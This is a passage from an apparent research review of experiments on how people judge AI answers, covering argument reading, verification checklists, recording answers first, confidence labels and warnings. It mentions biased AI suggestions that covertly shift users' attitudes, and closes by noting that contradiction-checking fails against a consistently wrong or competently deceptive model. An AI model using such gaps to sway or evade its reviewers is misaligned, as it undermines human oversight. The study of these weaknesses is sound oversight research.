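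Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments made the Brier score worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. These scores seem to add the squared errors for both possible answers, so saying "50%" every time would score 0.5 instead of 0.25. Recchia and colleagues explain that the group without arguments trusted the model more, which improved its score because the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, the extra doubt among people who saw the arguments might have improved their score instead.

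These participants were working well outside their competence, and nobody asked them how likely they were to notice an error. The same paper's reanalysis of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues suggests what expertise might add. In that experiment, people working with an AI had done better than either people or the AI alone, but on factual questions they were less likely to be right if they sent the AI more than one message. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the AI. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the people contributed knowledge that the AI lacked rather than skill at judging its arguments, and this advantage will shrink as models learn more.

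### Looking things up after reading the AI's answer

Participants in the first experiment could check the model only by asking it more questions. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

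Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For one translation into Lojban, the list suggested finding the exact meanings of the two words that GPT-4 had translated as "cry" and "scream".

The lists did not help. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. The lists made people move less towards GPT-4's right answers, but no less towards its wrong ones. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A list can show reviewers where to look only if its author has some idea where the error is, and here the same model that made the error wrote the list.

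The online research also left people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, including in a second wave of the experiment that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any of GPT-4's claims. But a wrong answer can contain many true statements. If 95% of the statements in right answers and 85% of those in wrong answers are true, confirming one statement should raise the odds that the answer is right by only about 12%.

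Checking claims outside the chat, as the researchers who studied BCG's consultants recommend, may therefore work badly when people already have the AI's answer in mind. Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their results varied much more. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have pulled people towards its level of accuracy, helping weaker participants and holding back stronger ones. The group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so this is only weak evidence that experts should do their research before reading the AI's answer.

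### Telling people that they are overconfident

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, tried to correct people's confidence before they used an AI. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. In a preliminary study, 128 people judged 20 cases without AI. After each case, they learned whether they were right and whether their confidence matched the result. Despite this feedback, 91% of them were overconfident by more than five percentage points across the 20 cases.

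The 159 participants in the main study received the same feedback on 20 cases, followed by a report that compared their confidence with their accuracy and classed them as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then judged 20 new cases under one of three conditions. One group worked alone. A second answered each case, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and could then revise their answer. A third received help that depended on their earlier confidence and accuracy. Most of this group saw the AI's confident predictions immediately and its less confident ones only after answering.

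The AI was right in 15 of the 20 new cases, and its confidence was well calibrated. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence.

| Group | Right, first 20 cases | Right, next 20 cases | Calibration error, first 20 | Calibration error, next 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 19 points | 19 points |
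| Own answer first, then AI | 62.9% | 70.3% | 19 points | 9 points |
| Personalised AI help | 60.7% | 67.1% | 22 points | 13 points |

People who worked without AI were no more accurate and no better calibrated after the feedback. Everyone received feedback, so the study cannot show whether the feedback changed how people used the AI.

People who saw the AI's predictions became better calibrated, but probably because they copied the AI. Anyone who repeated its predictions and confidence would have looked well calibrated without understanding their own judgment any better. Among people who answered first and then saw the AI's predictions, those who agreed with it most were also the best calibrated. Cau and Spano attribute much of the improvement to this kind of agreement with the AI.

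Telling people that they are generally overconfident does not show them which answers to doubt. Being open to advice may not help them tell right answers from wrong ones either. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking rejected fewer of the AI's right predictions. They also tended to accept more of its wrong ones, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

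### Recording an answer first

Asking people to write down an answer before they see the AI's advice is meant to make them think for themselves. The evidence that it works is mixed. According to Cau and Spano's review of earlier research, several experiments found that it improved accuracy or helped people decide when to rely on the AI. In others, accuracy rose because people agreed more with the AI's advice, including its wrong advice.

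Their own data allow a rough test. The table compares overconfident participants who always answered first with those who received personalised help and usually answered first only when the AI was less confident.

| Group | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | Different answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered first | 86% | 11% |
| Personalised AI help | 76% | 18% |

Always answering first did not make people better at resisting wrong predictions. Over 20 cases, people with personalised help would follow, on average, about 0.5 fewer wrong predictions and about one fewer right prediction than people who always answered first. These differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate how caution can also lead people to reject right predictions.

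People who record their own answer before seeing an AI's may still change it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the judgment of a deliberately biased AI. Participants changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's judgment first, so it cannot show whether answering first reduced the AI's influence.

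Recording an answer could be more useful as a warning to the reviewer. If an expert writes "55%, mostly guessing" and then approves the AI's argument at 95%, the expert can see how much of that confidence came from the argument. The quiz teams described earlier adopted an AI's answer almost every time they had no confident answer of their own. An organisation could send such cases to a second reviewer instead of asking for more caution in every case. None of these studies tested this use of recorded answers.

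### Showing how confident the AI is

If an AI shows how confident it is in each answer, reviewers can focus their doubt on the answers it marks as uncertain. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when these confidence levels are misleading. The 184 participants each answered 20 logic puzzles with five options per puzzle. After each answer, they saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI and could change their answer. Every suggestion was labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and ten of the 20 were correct.

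The researchers had written the suggestions and confidence labels in advance. On eight puzzles the labels were well calibrated, with high confidence for right suggestions and low confidence for wrong ones. On seven the labels were reversed, and on the other five they showed medium confidence.

The table uses two ratios, and lower is better for both. The ratio for wrong acceptance is how often people gave up a right answer after a wrong suggestion, divided by how often they kept it. The ratio for wrong rejection is how often people who started with a wrong answer failed to benefit from a right suggestion, divided by how often they corrected their answer. A ratio of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common.

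| Measure | Well-calibrated labels | Badly calibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the suggestion | 20 points | 2 points |
| Wrong acceptance | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Wrong rejection | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Bad labels increased both kinds of error, but they increased wrong rejections far more. People rejected many correct suggestions because the AI had seemed unsure of them.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label did not fit the suggestion. A simpler explanation is that participants followed the labels. A badly calibrated label marks a wrong suggestion "high confidence" or a right one "low confidence", so people accepted more of the wrong suggestions and rejected more of the right ones. On this explanation, good labels helped because they were accurate, and participants did not have to be any better at checking.

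The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between realistic good and bad labels, because its good labels were always right and its bad ones always wrong. The good and bad labels also appeared on different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. Every suggestion had a label, so the results do not show whether well-calibrated labels are better than no labels, or whether badly calibrated ones are worse.

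Fregosi and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which found that overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. This can happen when people would otherwise reject too much good advice. But the overstatement would also make a wrong answer harder to resist.

Accurate confidence labels are among the most promising measures that researchers have tested on people judging AI answers, because they reduce both wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. They depend on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which was only weakly true of the LLMs that Sun and colleagues tested. A label also shows only the AI's chance of being wrong, so two experts would see the same label even if one catches far more errors than the other.

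### Warnings and other prompts for caution

A warning is the easiest measure, but there is good evidence that a general warning can fail. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people to write short essays with an AI that suggested ways to continue their sentences. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments.

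In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote without help, some received AI suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People who received the suggestions rated the tests nearly half a point more favourably on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list, and attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions.

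The second experiment tested whether telling people that the AI was biased would reduce its influence. The researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others immediately after it. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' attitudes towards the AI's position.

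These participants were writing rather than reviewing AI answers, and the questions had no agreed right answer, so changing their attitude was not necessarily a mistake. The result still matters for reviewers because most participants did not think the AI had influenced them. People who are warned that an AI is biased still have to work out which of their thoughts it has affected. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the biased suggestions.

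Requarth describes a similar result from 1997, when Fogg and Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Fogg and Nass repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played, but these players still rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback did. Requarth argues that experts may reject every bad suggestion an AI makes and still change their minds about which questions matter. The measures in these studies would not detect that change.

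Even when warnings do make people more careful, they may not make them more discerning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved problems from the US law-school admission test or estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried three measures:

- a disclaimer that stayed on the screen
- highlighting on the words the model was least sure of
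- advice that implied the answer without stating it, so that readers had to take the last step themselves

Each measure reduced acceptance of wrong answers in at least some conditions, but in general none made people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after deciding badly. The highlighting was meant to show readers where to look, but a model's uncertainty about which word to use is not a reliable sign of errors in its reasoning.

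Visible contradictions may be a better guide for reviewers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on an LLM's wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In a related study by the same researchers, participants who noticed signs of unreliability read the answers more thoroughly. The researchers suggest using software to find and highlight inconsistencies. Unlike a disclaimer, highlighting would direct the reviewer to a particular step without adding doubt about consistent answers.

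Checking for contradictions would help only with errors that produce them. Many of the people who overruled GPT-3.5 in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment had caught it contradicting itself. The researchers expect this approach to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive. A reviewer who had learned to rely on contradictions would find none in such a model's argument, and might trust it more as a result.
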